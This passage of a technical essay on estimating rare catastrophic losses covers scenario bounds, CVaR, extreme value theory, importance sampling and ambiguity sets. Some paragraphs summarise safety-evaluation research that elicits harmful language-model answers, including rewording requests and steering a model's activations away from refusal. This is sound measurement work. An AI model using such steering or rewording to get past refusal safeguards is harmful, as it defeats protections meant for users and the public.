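The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than $d$ successes in $n$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $\varepsilon$. For problems that always have exactly $d$ support constraints, the bound is an equality, so no tighter bound holds in general. With $d=1$ it reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, the formula behind the rule of three. For the wall and the thirty-year record, it gives 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly chance of a worse storm is below 9.5 per cent.

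Suppose a design has ten adjustable numbers, the permitted violation probability is 1 per cent, and the permitted chance of an unlucky sample is 1 in 100,000. Campi and Garatti's formula requires 2,942 scenarios. The original result of Calafiore and Campi, which uses a cruder inequality to get from the average to a single sample, would require about 100 million. With the newer formula, extra confidence adds few scenarios, but cutting the violation probability to 0.1 per cent raises the requirement to 29,513. Some of the 2,942 scenarios are needed only because the same data are used to choose the design and to certify it. If the designer fixed the design first and then tested it on fresh scenarios, 1,146 without a violation would give the same assurance.

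This guarantee is attractive for rare harms because it does not depend on the shape of the distribution. In one of Campi and Garatti's examples, the designer draws 1,650 points in a plane from an unknown density and finds the narrowest strip that contains them all. With confidence of about 99.999 per cent, the strip contains at least 99 per cent of the probability, whatever the density is. The guarantee therefore covers unseen outcomes, including ones nobody has imagined.

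The guarantee depends heavily on where the sample comes from. Calafiore and Campi point out that their method uses the probability distribution both to draw the scenarios and to measure violations. If the scenarios come from a simulator, the guaranteed 1 per cent is 1 per cent of simulated cases. In the plant example, a simulator that lacks the missing part will produce no leaks in 2,942 runs of policy B, or in 2.9 million. In 2,942 real runs, the probability of at least one leak would be about 99.7 per cent.

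Real observations can also come from the wrong process, and even a small change in conditions can matter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They then had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability was about 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the most harmful rewording. A tester who sampled only the original wording could collect any practical number of answers without seeing a harmful one, and the limit computed from them would be valid only for that wording.

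Convexity is a further restriction. It suits sizing a tank much better than training a neural network, whose safe settings generally do not form a convex set.

### From the probability of a violation to its size

Like a chance constraint, the scenario bound limits the probability of a violation but not its size. Calafiore and Campi give an extreme example with one adjustable number, which the designer wants to keep as small as possible. The number has to be at least 1,000,000 in one scenario out of a million, and zero is enough in all the others. A design that works in every scenario therefore has to set it to at least 1,000,000. A sample of 2,942 scenarios misses the bad one 99.7 per cent of the time, and the method then returns zero. The violation probability is one in a million, which satisfies the bound, but the shortfall when a violation happens is a million. *Worst-Case Violation of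 Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* addresses this problem with an upper bound on the degree of violation as well as its probability. The example shows that such a bound can't come from the sampled constraints alone. It also requires a limit on how much worse an unseen scenario can be than the sampled ones.

In finance the same difficulty has been at the centre of a long dispute over whether banks should use VaR or CVaR. Davis (2014), in *Verification of Internal Risk Measure Estimates*, argues that the main weakness of CVaR is its dependence on a part of the distribution that the data do not reach. Suppose the data are good enough to estimate every VaR down to some small fraction γ, with γ below α, and then run out. Write $q$ for the last reliable figure, the loss exceeded with probability γ. Suppose also that beyond $q$ the losses follow a power law, $P(Z>z)=\gamma\,(z/q)^{-\kappa}$,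 where the *tail index* κ is larger than 1 and a smaller κ means a heavier tail. In the notation used here, Davis's formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\int_{\gamma}^{\alpha}\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du+\gamma\,\frac{\kappa}{\kappa-1}\,q\right).$$

The data determine everything in this formula except κ, and CVaR grows without limit as κ falls towards 1. The table shows this effect for α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01.

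| Tail index κ | Average loss beyond $q$ | Contribution to CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 $q$ | 0.3 $q$ |
| 2.35 | 1.74 $q$ | 0.35 $q$ |
| 1.5 | 3 $q$ | 0.6 $q$ |
| 1.1 | 11 $q$ | 2.2 $q$ |
| 1.01 | 101 $q$ | 20.2 $q$ |

The second row is the index that Davis estimated for weekly losses on London's FTSE 100 share index, using the 50 worst returns in his data. The curve through those 50 points can be extended beyond the last of them, but no observation supports the extension. Davis concludes that every CVaR estimate rests on assumptions about the tail that no finite data set can verify.

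The same conclusion holds without power laws. If we add an event with probability 1 in 20,000 to any loss distribution, about 95 per cent of samples of 1,000 will not contain it, and those samples will look like samples from the original distribution. But the event's loss can be arbitrarily large, so the true CVaR can be too. Without an outside limit on losses, no formula applied to the sample can give a finite upper limit on CVaR that is reliable for every distribution.

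VaR is much easier to check. Davis predicted the level that the next week's FTSE return would exceed 10 per cent of the time, using little more than the second-largest of the previous 20 returns and a correction for past errors. After the first 50 weeks, the running share of weeks in which the return exceeded the predicted level stayed between 8.96 and 11.22 per cent, including during the financial crisis of 2007–09. He also warns that such checks can be too easy to pass. Predicting an absurdly high level on 95 dates out of 100 and an absurdly low one on the other five gives almost exactly the right exceedance rate at the 5 per cent level, but no information about the market.

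Because of these difficulties, Davis favours replacing CVaR with the median loss beyond VaR, which is VaR at half the original α. This is reasonable for a trading desk that wants a stable figure to monitor, but it would be a poor choice for the plant. At α = 0.05 the median loss beyond VaR is 10 for policy A and 8 for policy B, even if the model includes the leak at its true rate. The median is easy to estimate because it leaves out the rarest losses, including the leak. Davis himself notes that measures that cut off the tail may miss real risk.

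### Tail assumptions in the bounds for CVaR

Statisticians have nonetheless derived limits on the error of a CVaR estimate, and the assumptions they need confirm Davis's point. *Concentration bounds* limit the probability that an estimate from $n$ samples lies far from the true value. Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, prove such bounds for both measures. Theirs for VaR,

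$$\Pr\big(|\widehat{\mathrm{VaR}}-\mathrm{VaR}|\ge\eta\big)\le 2e^{-2nc\eta^2},$$

places no restriction on the tail. The constant $c$ depends only on how densely the losses lie around the VaR itself, where a sample usually has plenty of data.

For CVaR, earlier bounds of this kind required the losses to have a known maximum. Kolla and colleagues relax this and require the loss to be *sub-Gaussian*, which means that for some σ and every number $\lambda$,

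$$E\big[e^{\lambda(Z-E[Z])}\big]\le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2},$$

or *sub-exponential*, which means that the inequality holds at least for $\lambda$ close to zero. The first condition makes large losses at least as rare as under a bell curve, and the second at least as rare as under an exponential curve. Both exclude every power law, including the one that Davis fitted to the FTSE. Their CVaR bound also limits only the probability that the estimate is too high. A designer worried about catastrophes mainly fears an estimate that is too low, which is what a sample without the catastrophe produces.

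A loss with a ceiling $M$ is always sub-Gaussian, with σ no larger than $M/2$, so policy B satisfies the condition both in the model and in reality. In the model a σ of 4 is enough, but in reality the ceiling of 100,000 guarantees only that 50,000 is enough. As with the moment limits in the previous section, the guarantee depends on where the engineer gets σ, and a sample with no leak in it suggests the smaller value.

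### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

*Extreme value theory* replaces the guess about the tail with a theorem about its shape. If the distribution of the largest of $n$ independent losses, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges as $n$ grows, the limit belongs to one of three families. The Fréchet family arises from power laws, the Gumbel family from lighter tails such as the exponential, and the Weibull family from certain losses with a finite maximum. An analyst can fit the appropriate family to the few largest observations and estimate the probability of losses beyond them. Engineers who design flood barriers combine this method with physical models, because they need probabilities for water levels that may be higher than any on record.

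The condition "if it settles down" carries most of the weight. An equivalent requirement is that, for some scale $a(t)$ that may change with the threshold $t$,

$$P\big(Z>t+a(t)\,x\;\big|\;Z>t\big)\;\to\;(1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}$$

as $t$ rises towards the largest possible loss. The number ξ is $1/\kappa$ for a power law, and for ξ = 0 the right-hand side becomes $e^{-x}$. In words, the excess over a high threshold must have the same shape at every still higher threshold. Most textbook distributions meet this condition, which is reasonable for rainfall if the same weather produces large storms and enormous ones. Policy B does not meet it. Once the threshold passes 8, every remaining loss is exactly 100,000, and no rescaling turns a single point into a smooth curve. The ordinary accidents come from one mechanism and the leak from another, so the sizes of the former contain no information about the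 latter.

Even where the condition holds, it describes a limit, and the analyst has to assume that the largest observations are already close to that limit. Davis lists extreme value theory among the remedies for CVaR that have their own drawbacks, because the theory covers independent draws from one distribution, which market returns are not.

Only a test on held-out data can show how well such an extrapolation works in practice. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test of this kind for language models, which a developer may test on a thousand requests and then release to users who send billions. The researchers generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each request, they measured the probability $p$ that the model would produce a particular harmful answer.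 This probability can be positive and measurable even if the model refuses every time someone sends the request.

They converted each probability to a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$, and assumed that the highest scores behave like those of the Gumbel family. The share $S(\psi)$ of requests with a score above ψ should then follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale,

$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b,$$

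with $a$ negative. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small evaluation set and extended it to the score that one request in 10,000 or 90,000 should exceed. When they forecast the most dangerous of 90,000 requests from a set of 900, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time. Over all combinations of set sizes the average error was larger, 1.7 orders of magnitude or a factor of about 50. A rival method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger in 72 per cent of cases, against 34 per cent for the extreme value method.

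These are respectable results for events a hundred times rarer than the evaluation set could contain, although a factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a safety case. The test was also easier than forecasting an unforeseen catastrophe. The evaluation requests and the later ones came from the same pool, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study shifts between the two. Real adversaries, however, adapt their requests to the model. The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, whereas going from a thousand requests to billions covers at least six. The argument for the Gumbel family was partly an analogy with other regularities in language models, so the main evidence for it is that it worked.

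More fundamentally, the researchers had specified the harmful answer in advance and could measure how close each request came to producing it. In many cases their sample contained no harmful answers, but it contained many near misses. The plant engineer could similarly record the strain on the vulnerable part in every run and extrapolate to the strain at which it breaks, but this would require a sensor on a part that the model omits.

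### Oversampling rare conditions

If waiting for a rare event takes too long, the designer can make it more common in the sample and correct for this afterwards. The technique is *importance sampling*. Instead of drawing outcomes from $P$, the designer draws them from another distribution $Q$ that favours harmful ones, and multiplies each by the density ratio $P(\omega)/Q(\omega)$. For a harmful event $H$,

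$$P(H)=E_Q\!\left[\frac{P(\omega)}{Q(\omega)}\,\mathbf 1_H(\omega)\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1_H$ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The formula is exact as long as $Q$ gives positive probability to every harmful outcome that $P$ allows.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on language models with safety training, which can look safe in a short test. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. To estimate these probabilities from fewer answers, they built an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity away from refusal, drew answers from that version, and reweighted them to reflect the original model. The estimates matched those from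 direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

They found a good $Q$ with the *cross-entropy method*, which draws trial answers under many different settings, gives the harmful ones their proper weights, and picks the setting under which those weighted answers are most likely. They searched over three settings: how strongly to shift the model, how many words to generate before switching back to the original, and how much of the original to mix in. The search can only return a distribution that these settings can produce.

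*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to learning controllers. A controller that learns to reduce CVaR at α = 0.05 by trial and error learns from only the worst twentieth of its runs, and may rarely encounter the conditions that cause them. The method adjusts the conditions of the training environment, using cross-entropy sampling to make dangerous ones more frequent and weights to correct for the change. In one test, a car follows another car whose random manoeuvres occasionally include an emergency stop, and the sampler can make these stops more common during training.

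The designer had to put emergency stops on the list of manoeuvres first. If the simulator has no parameter for a hazard, such as an object falling from the leading car, that hazard will not occur under any setting. Listing it with probability zero does not help, because its weight $P(\omega)/Q(\omega)$ would be zero however often it occurred under $Q$. If the plant engineer adds the missing part and guesses that it fails once in 100,000 runs, oversampling will quickly give a precise CVaR for policy B. At α = 0.05 this CVaR will be about 25 whatever the true failure rate is, because the weights restore the guessed rate.

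## Can an ambiguity set reach outcomes that the data do not contain?

A designer who does not trust any single distribution can hedge over an ambiguity set $\mathcal P$ of distributions. *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs for Data-Driven Optimization* recommends this especially when data are scarce or little trusted. 1,000 runs of policy B without a leak are such a case.

If the true distribution $T$ belongs to the set, then for every policy π

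$$E_T[Z_\pi]\le\sup_{Q\in\mathcal P}E_Q[Z_\pi].$$

Because this holds for all policies at once, it also holds for whichever policy the optimizer picks. Kuhn and colleagues describe how researchers use data to turn it into a guarantee. Given $n$ independent samples from $T$, researchers make the set just large enough to contain $T$ with a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. The worst-case value is then an upper confidence limit on the true expected loss. To account for a catastrophe, the set must include a distribution that gives it its true probability. Whether it does depends mainly on how the designer measures the discrepancy between two distributions.

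### The price of a new outcome in a φ-divergence ball

A *φ-divergence* compares two distributions through their density ratio at each outcome:

$$D_\phi(Q,P)=\sum_\omega P(\omega)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{Q(\omega)}{P(\omega)}\right),$$

where φ is a convex function that is zero at 1 and never negative. The ambiguity set is the ball of all distributions $Q$ with $D_\phi(Q,P)\le r$.

The formula divides by $P(\omega)$, so it needs a rule for outcomes to which $P$ gives probability zero. Suppose $P$ gives an outcome a tiny probability $p$ and $Q$ raises it to $a$. With $t=a/p$, the outcome contributes

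$$p\,\phi\!\left(\frac{a}{p}\right)=a\,\frac{\phi(t)}{t}.$$

As $p$ falls to zero, $t$ grows without limit, so the limit of $\phi(t)/t$ is the divergence added per unit of probability given to an outcome that the reference distribution excludes. If this limit is infinite, no ball of finite radius contains a distribution that gives the outcome positive probability. If it is finite, every ball of positive radius contains a distribution that gives the outcome a small positive probability.

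Love and Bayraksan classify the common divergences by this limit in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*. The last column of the table applies each divergence to policy B and shows how far the true distribution is from the model if the engineer has listed the leak but given it probability zero.

| Divergence | $\phi(t)$ | Limit of $\phi(t)/t$ | Truth from model, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
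| Kullback–Leibler | $t\ln t-t+1$ | infinite | infinite |
| Chi-squared, divided by the reference probability | $(t-1)^2$ | infinite | infinite |
| Chi-squared, divided by the new probability | $(t-1)^2/t$ | 1 | 0.002 |
| Burg entropy | $-\ln t+t-1$ | 1 | 0.002 |
| Hellinger | $(\sqrt t-1)^2$ | 1 | 0.002 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | ½ | 0.002 |

An engineer who knows only the name of a ball may not know whether it can contain the leak, because the names are used inconsistently. Two different divergences are called chi-squared, and only one of them can add the leak. Love and Bayraksan point out that several papers use the name "Kullback–Leibler" for what the table calls Burg entropy, which is the same formula with the two distributions swapped.

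Enlarging a Kullback–Leibler ball does not let it reach outcomes to which the model gives zero probability. Under policy B the model gives the ordinary accident a probability of 0.03, so a distribution that makes this accident certain has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.03)$, or about 3.5, from the model. The worst case for B is a loss of 8 at that radius and at every larger one. CVaR is also a worst case over a φ-divergence ambiguity set, with a φ that Love and Bayraksan set to zero up to $1/\alpha$ and to infinity beyond.

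Some divergences stay finite when a distribution gives probability to outcomes that have none in the reference distribution. Such a divergence penalizes a given amount of added probability equally for every excluded outcome, so the worst-case distribution puts all of it on the outcome with the largest loss. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, conclude that the worst-case distribution can add at most one outcome to those with positive reference probability, as long as no two losses are equal. If an engineer lists ten disasters that never occurred in the sample, at least nine of them get zero probability in the worst case for a given policy.

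The probability added to an unobserved scenario can still be very large. Love and Bayraksan planned the capacity of two electricity generators for six scenarios of demand and availability. They assumed one observation of each scenario except the most expensive, which had none. The worst-case distribution in a Burg entropy ball sized for roughly 95 per cent confidence gave the unobserved scenario a probability of 63 per cent.

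Gao and Kleywegt regard this behaviour as a defect. They tested it on a newsvendor who must choose a stock level before knowing demand, which can be anything from 0 to 100. The Burg entropy ball produced a worst-case distribution with a spike at exactly 100, and the spike was huge when there were only 50 observations. Gao and Kleywegt had themselves chosen to end the list of possible demands at 100. They object that the designer's choice of list may be arbitrary and that the worst case is sensitive to it. This criticism is fair for the newsvendor, but in an industrial plant the largest possible loss may be set by the quantity of chemicals on site, so the end of the list can be one of the better-founded numbers in the model. Their test also compared only the shapes of the worst-case distributions, not how well the resulting decisions performed.

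### Setting the radius from a sample

For the φ-divergences that are smooth around $t=1$, Love and Bayraksan give the usual choice of radius:

$$r=\frac{\phi''(1)}{2n}\,\chi^2_{k-1,\,0.95},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $k$ is the number of listed outcomes, and the last factor is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. Total variation has a corner at $t=1$, so the formula does not cover it.

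Suppose the engineer lists three outcomes for policy B (no loss, a loss of 8 and the leak) and observes 1,000 runs without a leak. The radius is then 0.0030 for both Kullback–Leibler and Burg entropy. The Burg ball allows the leak a probability of up to $1-e^{-r}$, or about 0.3 per cent. This is exactly the rule-of-three limit, because the percentile for two degrees of freedom equals $2\ln 20$. The set therefore includes the true leak rate of 0.2 per cent, even though the sample contains no leak.

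After the same 1,000 runs, the Kullback–Leibler ball assigns the leak zero probability. About 13.5 per cent of all samples of this size contain no leak, and for each of these the ball excludes the true distribution. A set that is nominally 95 per cent reliable therefore contains the true distribution at most 86.5 per cent of the time. If the leak had a probability of 1 in 20,000, the figure would be at most 5 per cent. The formula is correct only asymptotically, in the limit as $n$ grows while the distribution stays fixed, so a sample that is easily large enough for the ordinary accidents can be far too small for a rare one.

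Listing more outcomes also enlarges the ambiguity set, because the radius rises with $k$. With 100 listed outcomes and the same 1,000 runs, the radius is about 0.062, and the Burg ball allows the worst unsampled outcome a probability of about 6 per cent. An engineer who lists every conceivable disaster may get a set too pessimistic to be useful for choosing a policy.

### Wasserstein balls and the distance to a catastrophe

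φ-divergences take no account of how similar two outcomes are. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate the problem with a photograph that has lost contrast, which they describe by the distribution of its grey levels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true image from the faded one is 5.05, but that of a third image, too dark to make out, is only 2.33. Any Kullback–Leibler ball around the faded image that contains the true one therefore also contains the dark one.

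The *Wasserstein distance* avoids this by accounting for how far probability has to move. The designer chooses a distance $d(\omega,\omega')$ between outcomes. Moving an amount $m$ of probability over a distance $d$ adds $m\times d$ to a total, and the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest total needed to turn one into the other. The true image is 30.7 from the faded one, and the dark image is 84.0 from the faded one.

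For a ball of radius $r$, it follows immediately that the amount of probability that can move a distance $d$ is at most

$$m\le\frac{r}{d}.$$

Unlike a Kullback–Leibler ball, a Wasserstein ball contains distributions that give probability to unrecorded outcomes, but the further an outcome is from the data, the less probability it can have. Suppose every recorded peak in a stormwater tank was at least 2 metres below the rim, and the designer chooses a radius of 0.05 metres. No distribution in the ball then gives an overflow more than a 2.5 per cent chance. Gao and Kleywegt show that one can construct the worst-case distribution by moving the recorded cases closest to the boundary of the safe region first. Near misses in the data therefore raise the worst-case probability of an accident, which is sensible.

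The worst-case distribution again has a simple structure. Gao and Kleywegt prove that if the reference distribution consists of $n$ recorded cases and a worst-case distribution exists, then there is one with at most $n+1$ points. Each recorded case moves to a single new place, except that one of them may split between two.

Sometimes no worst-case distribution exists because the adversary can always do slightly better by making the outcome more extreme. In one of their examples, the reference distribution puts all its probability at zero, and the loss is the amount by which the outcome exceeds some threshold. With radius $r$, the adversary can raise the expected loss to just below $r$ by moving a small probability $m$ from zero to $r/m$. Making $m$ smaller brings the expected loss closer to $r$, but it never reaches $r$. Distant outcomes can all contribute about the same amount because the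 loss grows in proportion to distance while the permitted probability shrinks in the same proportion. If the loss grows faster than the distance, the worst-case expected loss is infinite for every positive radius. A designer can prevent this by constraining a power $p$ of the distance instead, which changes the limit on the probability moved a distance $d$ to $(r/d)^p$, but this also reduces the weight of remote outcomes.

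The choice of distance therefore largely determines which catastrophes count. A leak is 100,000 away from a harmless run if distance is measured in loss, but it may be quite close if distance is measured by the strain on the part. If the designer sets the distance between any two different outcomes to 1, the Wasserstein distance becomes total variation, and how remote an outcome is no longer matters.

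A large enough radius also makes the probabilities irrelevant. If no two listed outcomes are more than $D$ apart, a ball of radius $D$ contains every distribution on the list. The adversary then puts all the probability on the worst listed outcome, so the problem becomes worst-case optimization over the list. *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) describes the ambiguity set as a way to adjust between two older methods. The designer minimises the expected loss when the set contains only the true distribution, and the worst-case loss when it contains every distribution on the support. Even then, the worst case is taken only over outcomes in the support.

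For policy B, the Wasserstein distance between truth and model, measured in loss, is 200, because 0.002 of the probability has to move a distance of 100,000. All the modelled losses of both policies lie within 10 of each other, so a radius of 10 already allows every distribution on those losses. An engineer looking at the model would have no reason to consider a radius of 200. A radius based on sampling error would be smaller still. If samples of 1,000 runs are drawn from the model, 95 per cent of them lie within about 0.085 of it, and a ball of this radius allows the leak a probability of at most one in 1.2 million.

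In the 13.5 per cent of samples without a leak, the distance from the sample to the true distribution is about 200, so an ambiguity set that contains the true distribution 95 per cent of the time must have a radius at least that large. As with the confidence limits for CVaR, the engineer cannot work out this radius from the sample alone.

### Moment sets

A *moment set* contains every distribution on a given support whose averages satisfy certain conditions. The conditions may fix the mean, the mean and variance, or a range for each. The data affect the set only through these averages, so its distributions can put probability on outcomes that never occurred.

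Kuhn and colleagues point out that two classical inequalities describe worst cases over such sets. *Markov's inequality* limits the probability that a nonnegative loss with mean μ reaches a level τ to at most $\mu/\tau$. If μ is no larger than τ, a distribution whose only outcomes are zero and τ attains this limit. *Chebyshev's inequality* also uses the variance $\sigma^2$, and limits the probability of being at least $k$ standard deviations from the mean to $1/k^2$. For $k\ge1$, the distribution that attains this limit is supported on the mean and the two points $k$ standard deviations from it. The data need not contain any of these points.

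Adding the modelled variance as a constraint makes the ambiguity set smaller, but here it makes the error worse. The modelled mean loss under policy B is 0.24, so Markov's inequality limits the probability of the leak to one in about 417,000. The modelled variance is about 1.86, so Chebyshev's inequality lowers that limit to about one in 5.4 billion. With the true mean of 200.24, Markov's inequality would give a limit of 0.0020024, which is almost exactly right. As with the moment limits on CVaR, the error comes from taking the moments from the model.

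Designers usually allow for errors in the estimated moments. A set proposed by Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye contains the distributions whose mean is close to the sample mean and whose average squared deviation from the sample mean is at most $\gamma_2$ times the sample variance. Kuhn and colleagues report that, with enough independent samples, $\gamma_2$ and the limit for the mean can be chosen so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence. For policy B, the true average squared deviation is about 20 million, while the variance of a typical sample without a leak is about 1.86. For the set to contain the true distribution in 95 per cent of samples of 1,000 runs, $\gamma_2$ would have to be around ten million, which nobody would choose without already knowing about something like the leak.

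### The support is an input

The next table shows the largest probability of the leak that each set allows after 1,000 clean runs whose losses match the model, assuming that the engineer has put a loss of 100,000 on the list. The true probability is one in 500.

| Ambiguity set | Largest probability of the leak |
|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler ball, any radius | 0 |
| Burg entropy ball, radius 0.0030 | 1 in 334 |
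| Wasserstein ball measured in loss, radius 0.085 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Mean fixed at 0.24 | 1 in 417,000 |
| Mean and variance fixed at the modelled values | 1 in 5.4 billion |

Only the Burg entropy ball contains the true distribution, because the divergence added by including a new outcome does not depend on how extreme the outcome is. Gao and Kleywegt criticise this property. Their criticism is right if the unseen outcomes resemble the seen ones, as with demand for newspapers. If a catastrophe comes from a separate mechanism, as the leak does, there is no basis for assuming that distant outcomes are less likely.

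The results in this table depend mainly on the assumption that the loss is on the list. If the list for policy B ends at 8, all five entries become zero. Kuhn and colleagues define every ambiguity set in their survey on a fixed closed set of possible outcomes, which the designer supplies before any of the mathematics begins. Their guarantees assume that the samples come from a distribution on that set. An event that the model does not represent, such as the collapse of a tank wall, is therefore outside all of these ambiguity sets.

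Listing possible losses instead of causes gives an upper limit on the expected loss that covers unknown causes, but it may not help to choose between policies. The numbers from 0 to 100,000 include the loss from every accident up to that size, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Suppose the engineer puts a Wasserstein ball of the same radius $r$ around each policy's loss distribution. The adversary can raise the expected loss by $r$, up to the ceiling, so the worst case is $0.5+r$ for policy A and $0.24+r$ for policy B. B looks better at every radius until both reach the ceiling. With total variation balls, each policy's expected loss rises by $100{,}000\,r$ instead, and B still looks better at any reasonable radius.

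The result changes if the outcomes include causes. Suppose each outcome also states whether the part would fail under strain, and the engineer gives failure a probability of zero. Policy A does not strain the part, so the worst distribution in a total variation ball only makes A's ordinary accident more likely, which gives $0.5+10r$. Policy B does strain the part, so the worst distribution raises the probability that it fails, which gives $0.24+100{,}000\,r$. A is the better choice once $r$ exceeds about one in 385,000. The engineer needs to know that the part exists and which policy strains it, but not its failure rate.

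### What a well-chosen set can do

Defenders of ambiguity sets can fairly reply that wrong probabilities are a much more common problem than missing outcomes, and that the sets handle them well. Suppose the engineer includes the leak in the model but gives it a probability of one in 100,000, which is 200 times too low. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth from this model is only about 0.009, and with a guess of one in a billion it is still only about 0.027. The divergence grows with the logarithm of the error, so a moderately large ball covers even a very bad guess, provided that the guess is not zero. CVaR at α = 0.05 would not cover either guess, because it caps the density ratio at 20.

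Wasserstein balls can also protect against outcomes that are missing from the data but close to recorded ones, which no reweighting of the data can do. Gao and Kleywegt consider a system that costs money while it is switched on and earns money for each arrival it catches, such as a signal reaching a sensor. A controller fitted exactly to the recorded arrivals switches on only at those instants, so it earns nothing if future arrivals come a moment earlier or later. Hedging over a Wasserstein ball moves the recorded arrivals slightly, and the resulting controller stays on for intervals around the busy periods. In a preliminary test with ten recorded histories, this controller switched on and off at roughly the same times as the best controller for the true process.

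The support can also be wide without being arbitrary if it ends at a physical ceiling on losses. Such a ceiling can help the engineer choose between policies if the radius depends on how much evidence there is for each. Suppose policy A has had a million runs without a loss above 10, and policy B has had 1,000 runs without a loss above 8. The engineer lists 100,000 as a possible loss for both and uses Burg entropy balls with the radius from the formula. The worst-case expected loss is about 0.8 for A and about 300 for B, so the engineer keeps A, even without knowing about the weak part.

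This caution applies to any new policy, including a harmless one. Policy B would need about 535,000 clean runs to overtake A. A version of B without the weak part could eventually complete that many, at considerable expense. The actual B leaks once in 500 runs on average, so it would almost certainly fail long before reaching that number.

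## How does an optimizer shift losses to where a correct model's risk measure gives them too little weight?

A risk limit can fail even if the model is right. An optimizer tries to satisfy the limit while giving up as little of its objective as possible. If the risk measure gives little weight to losses in some outcomes, the optimizer may do this by moving losses into those outcomes. The main results on this problem come from finance, where the optimizer is an investor or a trader and outcomes have market prices.

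### An investor under a VaR limit

Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), consider a risk-averse investor who maximises the expected utility of her wealth at a fixed date. The market is *complete*, meaning she can buy any pattern of wealth across states of the world, at a separate price for each state. One unit of wealth in a bad state usually costs more, relative to the state's probability, than one unit in a good state, because people most want money when times are bad. Her value-at-risk (VaR) limit requires her wealth to reach some floor with probability at least 1 − α.

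The optimal plan divides the states into three groups. In the good states she follows the same rule as an investor without a limit, though with slightly less wealth. In the intermediate states she buys just enough protection to reach the floor. In the worst states, where protection costs most and which have a total probability of exactly α, she buys none. These states are the same whatever her preferences or initial wealth. She pays for the intermediate protection partly with wealth from the worst states, so she has less there than she would have had without the limit.

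Suppose, for example, that the investor has 100, her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, and there are three states. The VaR limit requires wealth of at least 90 with probability 95 per cent. The last two columns show two other limits. One caps the average shortfall below 90 at 1, and the other requires wealth of at least 90 in every state.

| State | Probability | Price of 1 unit | No limit | VaR limit | Average-shortfall limit | Floor in every state |
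|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.80 | 0.64 | 125.0 | 115.3 | 109.4 | 105.6 |
| Intermediate | 0.15 | 0.24 | 62.5 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Bad | 0.05 | 0.12 | 41.7 | 38.4 | 70 | 90 |

The VaR limit cuts the probability of falling below 90 from 20 to 5 per cent but raises the loss in the bad state from 58.3 to 61.6. The investor gives up wealth in the bad state because keeping it would not help her meet the limit, not because she wants larger losses. Meral (2019), in *Comparison of various risk measures for an optimal portfolio*, restates Basak and Shapiro's more general result that, for a standard family of risk-averse utility functions, the expected extreme loss is at least as large with a VaR limit as without one.

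Basak and Shapiro suggest that this behaviour may help to explain the large losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, when many of them apparently used VaR models, but they do not test this on the firms' records. The effect depends on how prices move. According to *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, the risk of sudden price jumps pushes an investor with a VaR limit towards insuring every state, which reduces the problem.

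A limit on the size of losses works better for this investor. Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected loss, with each state weighted by its price, and Meral analyses a version weighted by probability, as in the table. Under either limit, the investor's wealth still falls below the floor in the most expensive states, but she partly insures against them and has more wealth there than she would without a limit.

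### A payoff with zero CVaR at every scale

CVaR takes account of the size of losses, so one might expect it to solve the problem for everyone. Consider a position that gains 1 with probability 99.99 per cent and loses 99 with probability 0.01 per cent. At α = 0.01, the worst 1 per cent of cases consists of the whole loss and enough of the gain to fill the remaining 0.99 per cent. In terms of loss, where a gain counts as negative, the average is

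$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.01}=\frac{0.0001\times 99-0.0099\times 1}{0.01}=0.$$

A position a million times larger gains 1 million or loses 99 million, but its CVaR is still zero. Any nonnegative CVaR limit therefore allows the position at every scale. A VaR limit restricts the position even less, because under VaR the original position is equivalent to a sure gain of 1.

The position has an expected gain of 0.99 per unit, so someone who cared only about averages could reasonably want as much of it as possible. A risk limit is meant to restrain such a person when the possible loss becomes intolerable, but CVaR never does so here.

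The danger is greater if the person taking the position does not bear the full loss. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, study such agents. A trader who bankrupts a bank loses a job and a reputation, but no more, however large the bank's loss. Shareholders also have limited liability. Armstrong and Brigo describe these agents with an *S-shaped* utility function, a form introduced by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which is concave for gains and convex for losses. Their main condition is that, for large enough losses,

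$$u(x)>-c\,|x|^{\eta}\qquad\text{with } 0<\eta<1.$$

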